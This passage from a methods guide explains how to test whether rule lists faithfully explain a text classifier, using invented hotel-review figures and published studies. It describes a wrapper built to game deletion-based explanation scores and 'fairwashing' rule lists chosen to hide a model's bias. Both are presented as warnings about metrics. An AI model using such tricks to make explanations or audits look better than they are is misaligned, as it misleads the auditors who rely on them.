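If the rule list's disagreement with the classifier is 0.06, and always predicting 0.40 gives a disagreement of 0.19, the skill is 1 − 0.06/0.19, or about 0.68. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the list does no better than the constant prediction, and a negative value means it does worse.

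Burger's experiment shows how an average can hide poor agreement in a small region. Burger trained a small neural network on two-dimensional data, chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a simple logistic model around each one. Over the whole neighbourhoods, average disagreement was 0.054 and average skill was 0.74. Close to the chosen points, disagreement was 0.109 and skill was 0.26. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so they hardly affected the average. Fitting the logistic models to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were too simple near the boundary. The hotel's owner could check for the same problem by computing fidelity separately for reviews that the classifier gives a probability near 0.5.

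Some studies compare log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of probabilities. The step from 0.98 to 0.998 is large in log-odds, which is appropriate if the owner cares about near-certain predictions. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses log-odds to compare surrogates with the medical risk models they imitate. The average difference was 0.126 for surrogates built by a language model and 0.186 for those built by an analyst. A difference of 0.126 would turn a risk of 50% into about 53%, or a risk of 5% into about 5.6%.

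Two models' log-odds can correlate strongly just because the models usually choose the same answer. Suppose both models' log-odds average +3 on one half of the texts and −3 on the other, and within each half they vary independently of each other with a standard deviation of 1. The squared correlation over all the texts would still be 0.81. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether one language model can stand in for another, found a milder case. Across pairs of eleven models answering yes-or-no questions, the median squared correlation was 0.718 overall, but 0.498 among questions whose true answer was yes and 0.407 among the rest. The owner should therefore report correlations within each label as well as overall.

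### What to compare the figure with

A fidelity of 90% could be excellent or trivial, depending on what other surrogates achieve on the same reviews. The figures below are also from the invented example.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Classifier's 80 errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 60.0% | 45 |
| List of the same size over literal words | 82.0% | 38 |
| Cluster list fitted to the true labels | 89.5% | 36 |
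| Cluster list fitted to the classifier's labels | 90.0% | 40 |
| Unrestricted surrogate | 96.0% | 62 |

Agreement on errors needs to be compared with baselines, just as fidelity does. In 45 of its 80 errors, the classifier labelled a complaint positive, so a rule that always answers "positive" repeats more of the errors than the owner's list does.

Comparing the cluster list with the word-only baseline shows what the clusters contribute. Both lists label the same reviews, so the owner can ignore the reviews on which both agree or both disagree with the classifier. Suppose only the cluster list agrees with the classifier on 130 reviews, and only the word list does on 50. The difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.6. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven couldn't plausibly come from tossing a coin for each review. Gao and colleagues made paired comparisons of this kind.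 In their sarcasm task, their scorecard beat literal words by 8.7 points, with a wider interval of 3.5 to 13.7.

Comparing the owner's list with rules fitted to the true labels shows how much the list reflects this particular classifier. In the example, the rules fitted to the true labels have almost the same fidelity as the owner's list and repeat only four fewer of the classifier's errors, so there is little sign that the list captures anything beyond the task. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares methods for making large collections of decision trees readable, includes a tree fitted to the true outcomes as its reference for a similar purpose.

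This comparison matters even more if the rules will replace the classifier. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested linear surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers. Several closely matched their network's predictions but were less accurate than the network on the true values, and some were also less accurate than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

The unrestricted surrogate can be any model, readable or not, that learns the classifier's labels from the building set. It agrees with the classifier on 96% of texts, so the classifier's behaviour is quite predictable from the text. It also repeats 62 of the classifier's errors, so most of the mistakes are predictable too. The gap between the rules' 90% and the surrogate's 96% is the agreement lost by keeping the rules readable. In J-Miner's experiments, an unrestricted small model averaged 92.8%, four points above the scorecards.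 An unrestricted model's score is only an approximate ceiling for readable rules. On toxicity, the unrestricted model reached 88.5% and the scorecard 90.5%, probably because the scorecard's conditions came from inside the classifier.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* identifies two sources of disagreement, the conditions and the small size of the rules, and either could explain the gap. The owner can separate them by calculating the highest agreement that any rules over the same conditions could reach. Three yes-or-no conditions allow only eight kinds of review, and agreement is highest when each kind gets the classifier's more common label. If that agreement is only 90.3%, changing the rules without changing the conditions won't help, and the owner needs more clusters or better ones.

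### Surrogates of essay-scoring models

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, compared several surrogates before interpreting any of them. They trained six models to score school essays, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits, Expression and Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). Each prompt had about 12,700 essays. They described every essay with 61 features, such as average sentence length and the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences, and tried to reproduce the models' scores from those features.

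Because a score is a number, they measured fidelity with $R^2$, which is the same as Burger's skill if the constant forecast is the model's average score:

$$R^2=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(\bar f,f)}$$

Here $f$ gives the model's score for an essay, $g$ gives the surrogate's, and $\bar f$ is the average of the model's scores.

| Surrogate | Range of $R^2$ over the six models |
|---|---|
| Linear, six groups of features chosen from theory | .33–.57 |
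| Linear, three to ten clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 |
| Linear, up to eight statistical factors | .43–.86 |
| Random forest (100 decision trees), all 61 features | .81–.95 |

The random forest did best for all six models, even though Hemenway and Wolfe gave it the harder test of scoring a held-out fifth of the essays, while they tested the linear summaries on the same essays they had fitted them to. An $R^2$ of .81 still leaves a typical error of 44% of the scores' standard deviation, and .95 leaves 22%.

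It isn't clear why the small summaries did so much worse than the forest. The forest may have done better because it can use thresholds and combinations of features, or because it had all 61 features while the summaries had only averages or factors. Testing a linear model with all 61 features on held-out essays would help to separate these explanations. The clustering may also have hurt the summaries' performance by averaging features that were strongly correlated in either direction, since two features that move in opposite directions could cancel out. Someone who clusters a classifier's features for a scorecard could easily make the same mistake.

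The forest has high fidelity but isn't readable, because it has 100 trees of up to ten questions each. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore used attribution scores to rank its features. The top feature for every model combined the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Even for Conventions, the features they had matched to the marking criteria accounted for only 12% to 18% of the importance of the top 15. The models' scores might depend on general quality instead of correct grammar, or the grammar features might have been too crude to measure correctness. A baseline that used only essay length would show how much of the .81 to .95 depends on more than length.

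### Thresholds chosen in advance

It's better to write down the requirements before opening the test set, because an owner who has already seen a kappa of 0.79 may be tempted to decide that 0.75 is good enough. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) provide a possible template in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. They studied three neural models that fill in missing labels in a table using its labelled rows, and proposed a simple rule for how each model does this. One rule takes a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the model's attention to each. They call a rule faithful if it meets four conditions.

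| Condition | Threshold | Hotel's list |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between probabilities | At least 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gap in accuracy | At most 3 points | 2.0 points |
| Cohen's kappa | At least 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the model named by the rule | Yes | Not yet tested |

The hotel's list would narrowly fail two of the conditions. But kappa, like fidelity, is an estimate, and its interval here is about 0.75 to 0.83. The owner should also decide in advance whether just the estimate or the whole interval has to reach the threshold.

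The rules for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 met all the conditions on 40 and 43 of 49 datasets, respectively. The voting rule for the third model, Mitra, had a correlation of 0.89 but missed the accuracy condition, with an average gap of 4.5 points. Biloš and colleagues call their thresholds conventional and report that small changes to the correlation and accuracy thresholds shifted the counts by only a few datasets.

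The counting method may matter more. In another of the paper's comparisons, the voting rule for TabPFNv2 was on average 5.0 points less accurate than the model, a larger gap than Mitra's. A rule can pass on most datasets and still have a poor average if it fails badly on the rest. An owner with several kinds of text needs to specify beforehand whether the rules must pass on each kind or only overall.

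The accuracy condition is also weaker than it looks, because rules can be as accurate as the classifier and still make their mistakes on entirely different texts. For an audit, the owner could instead require the rules to repeat clearly more of the classifier's errors than rules fitted to the true labels do. The hotel's list would fail this test because it repeats 40 of the errors, while rules fitted to the true labels repeat 36.

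### How a fidelity figure gets inflated

Measuring fidelity on the texts used to build the rules can inflate it. A tree with one leaf per review would agree with the classifier on every review used to build it but might be useless on new ones. Keeping the best-scoring of many versions also inflates fidelity, but usually by less. If 40 versions all had a true fidelity of 90% and the chance errors in their scores were independent, the best would score about 92% on 1,000 reviews. Versions of the same rules share much of this chance error, so the real effect is usually smaller.

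Near-duplicates can make a test set less independent of the building set. Guests post the same review on two sites, and spammers send slightly altered copies of one message. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 test reviews are near-copies of reviews in the building set, and the rules agree with the classifier on all of them. Fidelity on the other 850 is then only 88.2%. The owner can find near-copies by looking for pairs of reviews with very similar vectors or long shared runs of words. Each group of copies should go into a single set before the owner builds anything.

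Some datasets are so easy that almost any rules closely match the classifier. One of J-Miner's tasks sorts requests to a voice assistant into three kinds. Rules using 16 literal words matched the classifier on 98.0% of the 297 test texts, and J-Miner's rules matched it on 99.3%, a difference of four texts. The classifier also made no errors on that test, so it can't be used to check whether the rules reproduce the classifier's errors.

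Features that depend on the prediction can raise fidelity without explaining anything, as may have happened with UNRAVEL's signed levels. To check for this, the owner can compute the same kind of feature for words that should be irrelevant, such as "Tuesday" and "breakfast", and fit rules to those alone. If fidelity stays well above the majority baseline, the features probably encode the classifier's prediction.

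Finally, fidelity can depend heavily on how texts that match no rule are treated. Suppose the owner had kept only rule 1, which agrees with the classifier on 190 of the 200 reviews it decides. Its fidelity is 95% if only those 200 reviews count, 19% if the other 800 count as disagreements, and 78% if the other 800 get the default label "positive". The owner therefore has to state the coverage and the default along with any fidelity figure.

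## Testing whether the rules give the classifier's reasons

These tests have to detect cases like the earlier example, where a rule about dirt matches a classifier that responds to "refund". Suppose the classifier labels a hotel review negative if the guest asks for a refund and positive otherwise, and 1,000 test reviews divide as follows.

| | Asks for refund | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions dirt | 170 | 10 |
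| Doesn't | 12 | 808 |

The rule "if dirt, negative" agrees with this classifier on 170 + 808 = 978 of the 1,000 reviews, a fidelity of 97.8%. An owner who never considered refunds as a condition would have little reason to doubt the rule, because only 22 reviews complain about dirt or refunds but not both, and the disagreements on them look like noise. The owner can edit texts to create as many of these cases as the test needs.

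| Text | Dirt rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The sheets were dirty and I want a refund. | Negative | Negative |
| The sheets were dirty. | Negative | Positive |
| The lift was slow and I want a refund. | Positive | Negative |
| The lift was slow. | Positive | Positive |

Removing the refund from the first text flips the classifier's label, but replacing the dirty sheets with a slow lift doesn't. If the classifier were following the dirt rule, only the second change would flip the label.

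Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to use its inputs nonlinearly. A linear surrogate could therefore need race as an input to match the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.

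### Deleting a phrase, or keeping only the phrase

The simplest test deletes the words that an explanation points to and runs the classifier again. A second test keeps only those words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these tests into two scores. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label $j$, $r$ is the set of words the explanation points to, and $x\setminus r$ is the rest of the text, then

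$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the deleted words, while low sufficiency means that those words are almost enough by themselves to produce it. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.92 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.35 without "won't be back" and to 0.88 with only that phrase. Comprehensiveness is then 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04.

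The owner needs both scores because a review can contain more evidence than the classifier needs to choose a label. If "filthy bathroom" and "won't be back" are each enough for a negative label, deleting either one barely changes the prediction, even though the classifier responds to both. Testing each phrase by itself would show its effect. But that test would miss the importance of "not" in "not clean", because "not" by itself has almost no effect on the prediction, while deleting it flips the label.

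Deleting any words can lower the classifier's confidence, so the scores need a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each text by importance, deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the results. They then repeated this with the words ranked at random. The table shows their results for film reviews. LIME estimates each word's importance by deleting random words many times and fitting a linear model to the predictions. Attention weights are the weights a network uses to combine its word vectors.

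| Ranking of words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with passages people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention weights picked the words that people found most relevant, but deleting the words LIME picked affected the classifier more. DeYoung and colleagues therefore distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights were hardly better than random words, scoring 0.037 for comprehensiveness against 0.034. J-Miner's comparison with random deletions and ProtoSurE's deletion scores are tests of the same kind.

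A decision list needs a slightly different test because deleting a phrase doesn't always change the list's label. Rule 1 decides 200 of the hotel's test reviews, but 70 of them also meet the condition of rule 2. If the owner deletes "won't be back" from one of those 70, the list still labels it negative. The list's label changes only for the other 130, so the owner should check whether the classifier's label also changes for those 130 and stays the same for the 70.

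Deletion also can't test conditions about what a review leaves out. Rule 2 requires a dirty room and no praise for staff, so the owner has to add a sentence such as "The receptionist was lovely" and see whether the classifier switches to positive, as the rule list does. There are also no words to delete for the default rule, which decides most of the reviews. To test it, the owner can add a complaint about dirt to reviews that contain no praise for staff. The classifier should then label them negative.

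### What broken text does to the scores

Deleting words, like replacing them with padding, often leaves text that nobody would write. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far this can distort the scores in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was complete, contained only the words an explanation had picked, or was missing those words, and they wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. Complete texts went to the classifier as usual. If the picked words were missing, the wrapper set the probability of the original label to 0, and if only the picked words were present, it set that probability to 1.

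On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's F1 score on complete reviews stayed at 92.4, and the explanations for those reviews did not change. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the wrapper. Few people would build such a wrapper except to cheat, but it shows that a deletion score can depend almost entirely on texts that the classifier will never be given in use.

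Several repairs involve training on texts with words masked or deleted. The owner could mask random words while training the classifier, so that texts with gaps resemble its training data, or delete the important words from all the training texts and measure how well a new classifier performs. Hsia and colleagues object that a retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. *Have We Learned to Explain?* instead trains a separate evaluator on masked texts and tests whether it can predict the label from the selected words. This was meant to catch explanations that leak the label through their choice of words, such as selecting a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple schemes of this kind that still get the best possible scores.

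For the hotel, natural rewording is better than deletion. The owner can change "The sheets were dirty" to "The sheets were white", which removes the complaint and leaves an ordinary sentence. "The sheets were spotless" would be a worse replacement because the added praise could itself flip the label. As a control, the owner can make an equally small change elsewhere in the same review, such as replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday". A language model can write these edits in bulk, but someone should read a sample to check that only the intended part has changed.

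### How DISCO moves phrases into new contexts

Another test keeps the phrase and changes the rest of the text. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) bases a rule-extraction method on this idea. The method looks for "shortcuts", phrases that push a two-label classifier towards one label regardless of the rest of the text. A typical rule from a film-review classifier is "because he's, negative".

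The method has three steps:

1. Find every phrase in the training texts that reaches a minimum frequency, using a sequence-mining algorithm called DESQ-COUNT. For film reviews, a phrase needed four to ten words and at least 20 occurrences.
2. Keep the phrases whose NPMI with one of the classifier's predicted labels is high enough.
3. Insert each remaining phrase into neutral contexts, which are pieces of other training texts that the classifier finds almost equally likely to be positive or negative. Keep the phrase if the average prediction for its label is above 0.7.

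A phrase such as "because he's" can have a high association score just because complaints tend to surround it. The third step addresses this weakness by moving the phrase into unrelated contexts.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, SBERT (a version of BERT that encodes sentences), and an LSTM. They used two sets of film reviews, Movies and SST-2 (which consists of single sentences), and two tasks with paired texts. In MultiRC, the classifier decides whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. In CLIMATE-FEVER, it decides whether a document is relevant to a claim about climate change. Rules for these two tasks combine a phrase from the question or claim with a phrase from the document. The counts below are for BERT.

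| Dataset | Frequent phrases or pairs | After association filter | After context check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 |

The context check removed three-quarters of the remaining phrases on SST-2 and a third on Movies, but only three of 130 on MultiRC and two of 79 on CLIMATE-FEVER. Either nearly all the associated pairs in those two tasks affect the classifier by themselves, or the check is too easy to pass there.

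### Planted shortcuts and human judges

Nobody knows all the shortcuts a real classifier has learned, so Zhang and colleagues planted some by adding meaningless phrases to the start of training texts. They did not change the test texts. On MultiRC, "ten nine eight seven" appeared mostly with false answers and "one two three four" with true ones. They added phrases to 20% or 80% of the training texts, and each phrase appeared with its intended label 60% or 90% of the time. Sushil and colleagues' synthetic sepsis records similarly gave them a known answer to check against.

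DISCO recovered every planted shortcut on MultiRC. When 80% of texts were altered and the planted phrases matched the label 90% of the time, it also found them on all the other datasets except SST-2. Phrases that matched the label less often were harder to find, but a classifier may not learn a phrase that matches only 60% of the time, and leaving out an unlearned phrase isn't a mistake. It's also unclear how much the planted phrases harmed the classifiers, because the abstract reports an 18.8% fall in performance while the discussion of the experiment calls the effect on test performance minimal.

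The test favours DISCO because the planted phrases are frequent and strongly associated with one label, and DISCO's first two steps select for those properties. A subtler shortcut, such as treating all long reviews as negative, would never become a candidate. The test also measures only how many planted shortcuts DISCO finds, not how many of its other rules are wrong. An owner who repeats the test has to train a new classifier, so a good result supports the extraction method but not any particular rule about the classifier in use.

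Zhang and colleagues also compared the rules with explanations of single predictions from two explainers, LIME and ExPred, on three of the datasets. They checked whether the words in a rule's phrase rank among the most important words in the texts the rule covers. Agreement was between 0.81 and 0.91, except for Movies with ExPred, where it was 0.695. But the measure is generous. In the worked example, a two-word phrase scores 0.89 even though one of its words is the least important of the three in the text. Adding the context check to the association filter changed agreement by only −0.010 to +0.045. ExPred also learns from passages that people have marked, so agreement with it may partly reflect plausibility.

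In the human study, four machine-learning developers judged whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning that it made no sense or was implausible for the task. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several judges, was perfect on MultiRC and at least 0.54 for BERT and SBERT on CLIMATE-FEVER. For the LSTM on SST-2 it was −0.041, slightly worse than chance, because many of the phrases were as short as "n't". The study didn't test whether the developers could use the rules to predict the classifier's mistakes.

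### Whether DISCO's rules deserve the word "causal"

Zhang and colleagues call their rules causal. The context check is an intervention, since it inserts a phrase and records the classifier's output. This is better evidence than association alone, but it supports a narrower claim than "causal" suggests.

The first problem is that splicing a phrase into a text can garble it. One of the spliced examples for the rule "was supposed to be, negative" begins "i was supposed to be when or how this movie will be released". If a classifier tends to label garbled text negative, almost any phrase inserted this way could appear to cause negative labels. A comparison with random phrases of the same length would detect this. The hotel's owner can avoid most of the garbling by inserting whole sentences. Suppose adding "We won't be back" to borderline reviews raises the average probability of a negative label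 from 0.50 to 0.81, but adding "We came by train" raises it to 0.58. The phrase itself then accounts for about 0.23 of the 0.31 increase.

Neutral contexts also make small effects look large. If the average of 0.7 is a probability, a phrase can pass by moving a text from 0.50 to 0.70, a change of 0.85 in log-odds. A change of the same size in the negative direction would lower a clearly positive review only from 0.95 to 0.89, leaving its label the same. Most reviews that a rule covers may not be borderline, so a phrase can pass the check and still seldom decide a label.

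Passing also doesn't show that the classifier is relying on a bad reason. "The best movie" should make an otherwise neutral review positive, and even a perfect classifier would respond to it. Zhang and colleagues leave human judges to distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Conversely, a phrase whose effect depends on its surroundings could fail even though the classifier uses it. "Cold" matters next to "breakfast" but may have no effect in a borderline sentence about parking.

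The check therefore shows that a phrase can change the classifier's output in certain artificial texts. To show that the phrase is why real reviews get their labels, the owner would also have to remove it from those reviews and see the labels change.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Two studies of image classifiers show that an explanation made of concepts can easily match a model's labels without being faithful. A concept here is a direction in the model's vector space, such as one for car tyres. It is much like the centre of a cluster of sentences.

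Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested the measures themselves. For a classifier with about a hundred kinds of object, they wrote a perfect explanation of the last layer, using the layer's own weights as the concepts and their importances. They then randomized the importances, and after that the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. One published measure does not use the importances, so it still gave a perfect score after the first change. Another gave 9% agreement with the classifier's labels for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the completely random one. This second measure trains a small neural network to connect the concepts to the model, and that network can apparently produce the agreement that should come from the concepts.

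Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's strength by its importance, adds up the results, and compares the totals with the model's scores for every class. With the correct concepts and random importances, this sum still matched the model's label 97.5% of the time, but the error in the probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.862. Even the best of the seven concept methods they tested had an error of 0.195, and another had an error of 0.628 while agreeing with the model on 98.9% of labels.

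SURF defines faithfulness as reproducing the model's outputs, however, which is closer to fidelity on probabilities than to a test of reasons.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, measured the effect of deleting concepts. Their method, LAD, uses a language model to list 25 visual features of a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and an image-and-text model to locate each feature in the pictures. It then finds the combination of these features that best reconstructs the classifier's internal vectors. The researchers also ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, in which the algorithm learned unnamed features instead of using the named ones.

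| ImageNet, 500 classes | Label agreement | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features located by name | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Features learned without names | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The first column, which the paper calls accuracy, measures a kind of fidelity, because it compares the model's labels before and after the reconstruction. This score was perfect for both versions, while the deletion score fell by almost half. An older method with unnamed concepts reached a deletion score of 0.939, so names aren't necessary for a high score. Kumar and Ahuja would also distrust the deletion scores, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may produce vectors that no real image would.

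The general warning applies to text, but these exact figures probably won't carry over. With a hundred classes, an explanation can give the right label and still get the other 99 probabilities badly wrong. With two labels, the first probability determines the second. Image regions are also easier to separate than words. The classifiers in Akash and colleagues' main experiments average the vectors of different regions before choosing a label, whereas a text classifier's vector for "clean" may already include information about the "not" before it. Removing "clean" from the text can therefore have a different effect from removing it from the internal vectors.

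### Tying rules to neurons with MechaRule

An owner with access to the model's internals can intervene there instead of editing the text. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) do this for language models with a method called MechaRule. It first learns rules that separate a model's successes from its failures, with conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". It then looks for neurons (here, single numbers in a layer's output) that change the outcome when ablated, that is, when their values are replaced with an average. Finally, for each of these neurons, it learns a rule that predicts which inputs the ablation will affect.

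Testing neurons one at a time would take too long, so MechaRule ablates large groups and splits a group in half only if ablating it has a big enough effect. In tests, this took 2.14% as many ablations as a full search. It found 129 of the 133 neurons whose ablation changed at least half of the outcomes for some group of inputs, but only 66% of the neurons above a 20% threshold.

Across arithmetic and jailbreaking tasks, Sovrano and colleagues found 399 neurons whose rules predicted the effects of ablation on held-out inputs with a correlation of at least 0.70. As a control, they shuffled the success labels before learning the first set of rules, and the number fell to 124. This is good evidence that the first rules help find the neurons. But they still found 342 when they divided the inputs by the similarity of their vectors, without any rules, so the first rules added only a modest number.

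The closest task to text classification was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. Qwen2-7B, which was right on 61.5% of the pairs, had 29 neurons with rules, and 23 of those rules passed the held-out test. For every correct answer, ablating at least one of the neurons made the model wrong. But with 29 neurons, this would happen for 99.8% of the correct answers even if ablating each neuron spoiled only a random fifth of them. Ablation also worked on HANS only when it was applied while the model read the input as well as while it wrote the answer, and an owner who tests a text classifier should probably do the same.

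As Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge, ablation shows at most that a neuron is necessary for a result, not that it is sufficient. A neuron can also be necessary because removing it damages the whole model. To rule this out, the owner can compare the share of labels that change where a rule's condition holds, $\delta_+$, with the share that change elsewhere, $\delta_-$:

$$\text{selectivity}=\delta_+-\delta_-$$

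If ablating a neuron changes the label of 60% of the reviews that mention dirt and 5% of the others, its selectivity is 0.55, which supports a link between the neuron and dirt. If it changes 60% of both groups, the selectivity is 0 and the result doesn't support a link. MechaRule's rules describe when a neuron affects the label, not which label the model will assign, so they can support a rule list but can't replace it.

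### The case against surrogates

Rudin thinks people should avoid creating the problem these tests address. A surrogate that agreed perfectly with a model would make the model unnecessary, so every useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a user can't know whether to trust its explanation of a given decision. Anyone looking for faults also has to check two models instead of one. For important decisions, Rudin would use a readable model from the start. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that people should use an unreadable model for important decisions only after proving that no readable model is similarly accurate.

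This argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record. Rudin claims equal accuracy mainly for such data, and the evidence for text is less favourable. Murdoch and Szlam's phrase lists, for example, were clearly less accurate than the LSTM on Yelp reviews. A hotel could still try a readable classifier first and measure how much accuracy it loses.

A further objection is that the person who supplies the surrogate can choose a flattering one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote an algorithm that searches for rule lists with a low value of

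$$(1-\beta)\,\text{disagreement}+\beta\,\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the weight of fairness and brevity. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they receive the favourable prediction. On US census data, a model that predicts high incomes had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The algorithm found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 0.058. On data about repeat offenders, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was a less convincing 74.8%.

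A rule list can hide a bias by disagreeing with the model on very few people. If half the people are women and the model predicts high incomes for 13 percentage points fewer women than men, a rule list can close the gap by predicting high incomes for an additional 13% of the women and still have 93.5% fidelity.

Checking fidelity on new people doesn't expose the trick. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the experiment with four datasets and four kinds of model. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the model had fidelity above 92% on the census data and above 81% on the offender data. Fidelity was similar for people outside the group used to build the surrogates, and even for other models trained on the same task. They recommend calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If the range is wide, the fairness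 of any one surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.

An auditor with permission to run the classifier can avoid much of this risk by measuring the gap between groups from the classifier's labels instead of the surrogate's, choosing the test texts independently, and listing every text on which the rules and the classifier disagree. The auditor then knows which cases make up Rudin's unknown 10%, although the rules can still give the wrong reason where the labels agree. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which is fair for a rule that nobody has tested by intervention. A rule that has passed such tests supports a stronger claim because the evidence comes from the classifier's own responses.

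The owner could publish these results for the hotel's list, along with its fidelity. The figures are invented. Each row covers 100 reviews that the list and the classifier both labelled negative and that the list labels positive after the edit.

| Edit | Classifier also turns positive | After an equally small irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: replace the "would not return" phrase | 78 | 4 |
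| Rule 2: replace the complaint about dirt | 31 | 5 |
| Rule 2: add praise for staff | 64 | 7 |

The classifier clearly responds to "would not return" phrases, and usually to praise for staff. Dirt has some effect, but in 69 of the 100 reviews the label stayed negative after the mention of dirt was removed. The classifier may have been responding to something else in those reviews, such as a demand for a refund, or the dirt may have been one of several complaints that were each enough. To find out, the owner can remove the refund demand alone, and then remove both it and the dirt. If removing the refund demand alone flips the label, dirt was the wrong reason for that review. If the label flips only when both are gone, either complaint was enough by itself.

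## Finding where the rules fail and repairing them

The hotel's list and the classifier disagree on 100 of the 1,000 test reviews. The owner can read all 100 in an afternoon, which is worth doing because many probably share a cause. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) separates systematic errors, where one fix resolves many failures, from random errors, such as new misspellings, which have no common cause and put a practical limit on performance.

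The owner can work through the disagreements in four steps.

1. Sort them by the rule that decided the review.
2. Cluster the reviews within each group, if there are too many to read.
3. Read samples from each cluster, along with some reviews on which the same rule agreed with the classifier.
4. Assign each disagreement to a cause, and check the cause by editing the text.

For the hotel, the first step gives 10 disagreements under rule 1, 30 under rule 2 and 60 under the default.

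The owner should read whole reviews rather than snippets. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a study in which five PhD students used a tool that showed short snippets of the texts a news classifier got wrong. Some students couldn't tell from a snippet whether the classifier or the "true" label was wrong. When a user copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the classifier's internal response sometimes changed, because it had depended on words outside the snippet.

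It is also important to read the reviews that the default got right, because a pattern found in its errors may be just as common there. Of the 60 complaints that the default missed, 36 contain a sentence that offers praise and then takes it back, such as "Lovely lobby, but the room was tiny." Only 14 of the 560 reviews that the default got right contain such a sentence.

### What each cause looks like

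The counts below are invented, like the rest of the hotel's figures.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Example | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed cluster | One condition matches sentences with different meanings | "Dirty room" also matches "We tracked in mud and nobody minded" | 17 |
| Missing condition | The same topic keeps coming up, and no rule mentions it | Street noise | 15 |
| Negation or contrast | A nearby word reverses or outweighs the matching phrase | "Not a speck of dirt"; "Lovely lobby, but…" | 44 |
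| Sarcasm | Only praise matches, but the classifier's label is negative | "Loved the 3 a.m. fire alarm" | 4 |
| Evidence spread over the review | Removing any one sentence leaves the classifier's label unchanged | Slow lift, weak coffee, thin towels | 6 |
| Unmatched text | No sentence is close to any cluster | "rm mingin, avoid" | 3 |
| Shift in the kind of text | Disagreements pile up in one source or after one date | A new site for business travellers | 4 |
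| None found | | | 7 |

Some of these causes are easy to confuse. The rules may fail on "Lovely lobby, but the room was tiny" because they miss the contrast, which also made phrases like "is a great" misfire in Murdoch and Szlam's lists, or because the classifier is responding to the tiny room, which no rule mentions. The owner can delete "Lovely lobby, but" and run the classifier on what remains, then on "The room was tiny, but what a lovely lobby." If the label is negative every time, the list needs a condition about small rooms. If the order of the two halves changes the label, the contrast itself matters.

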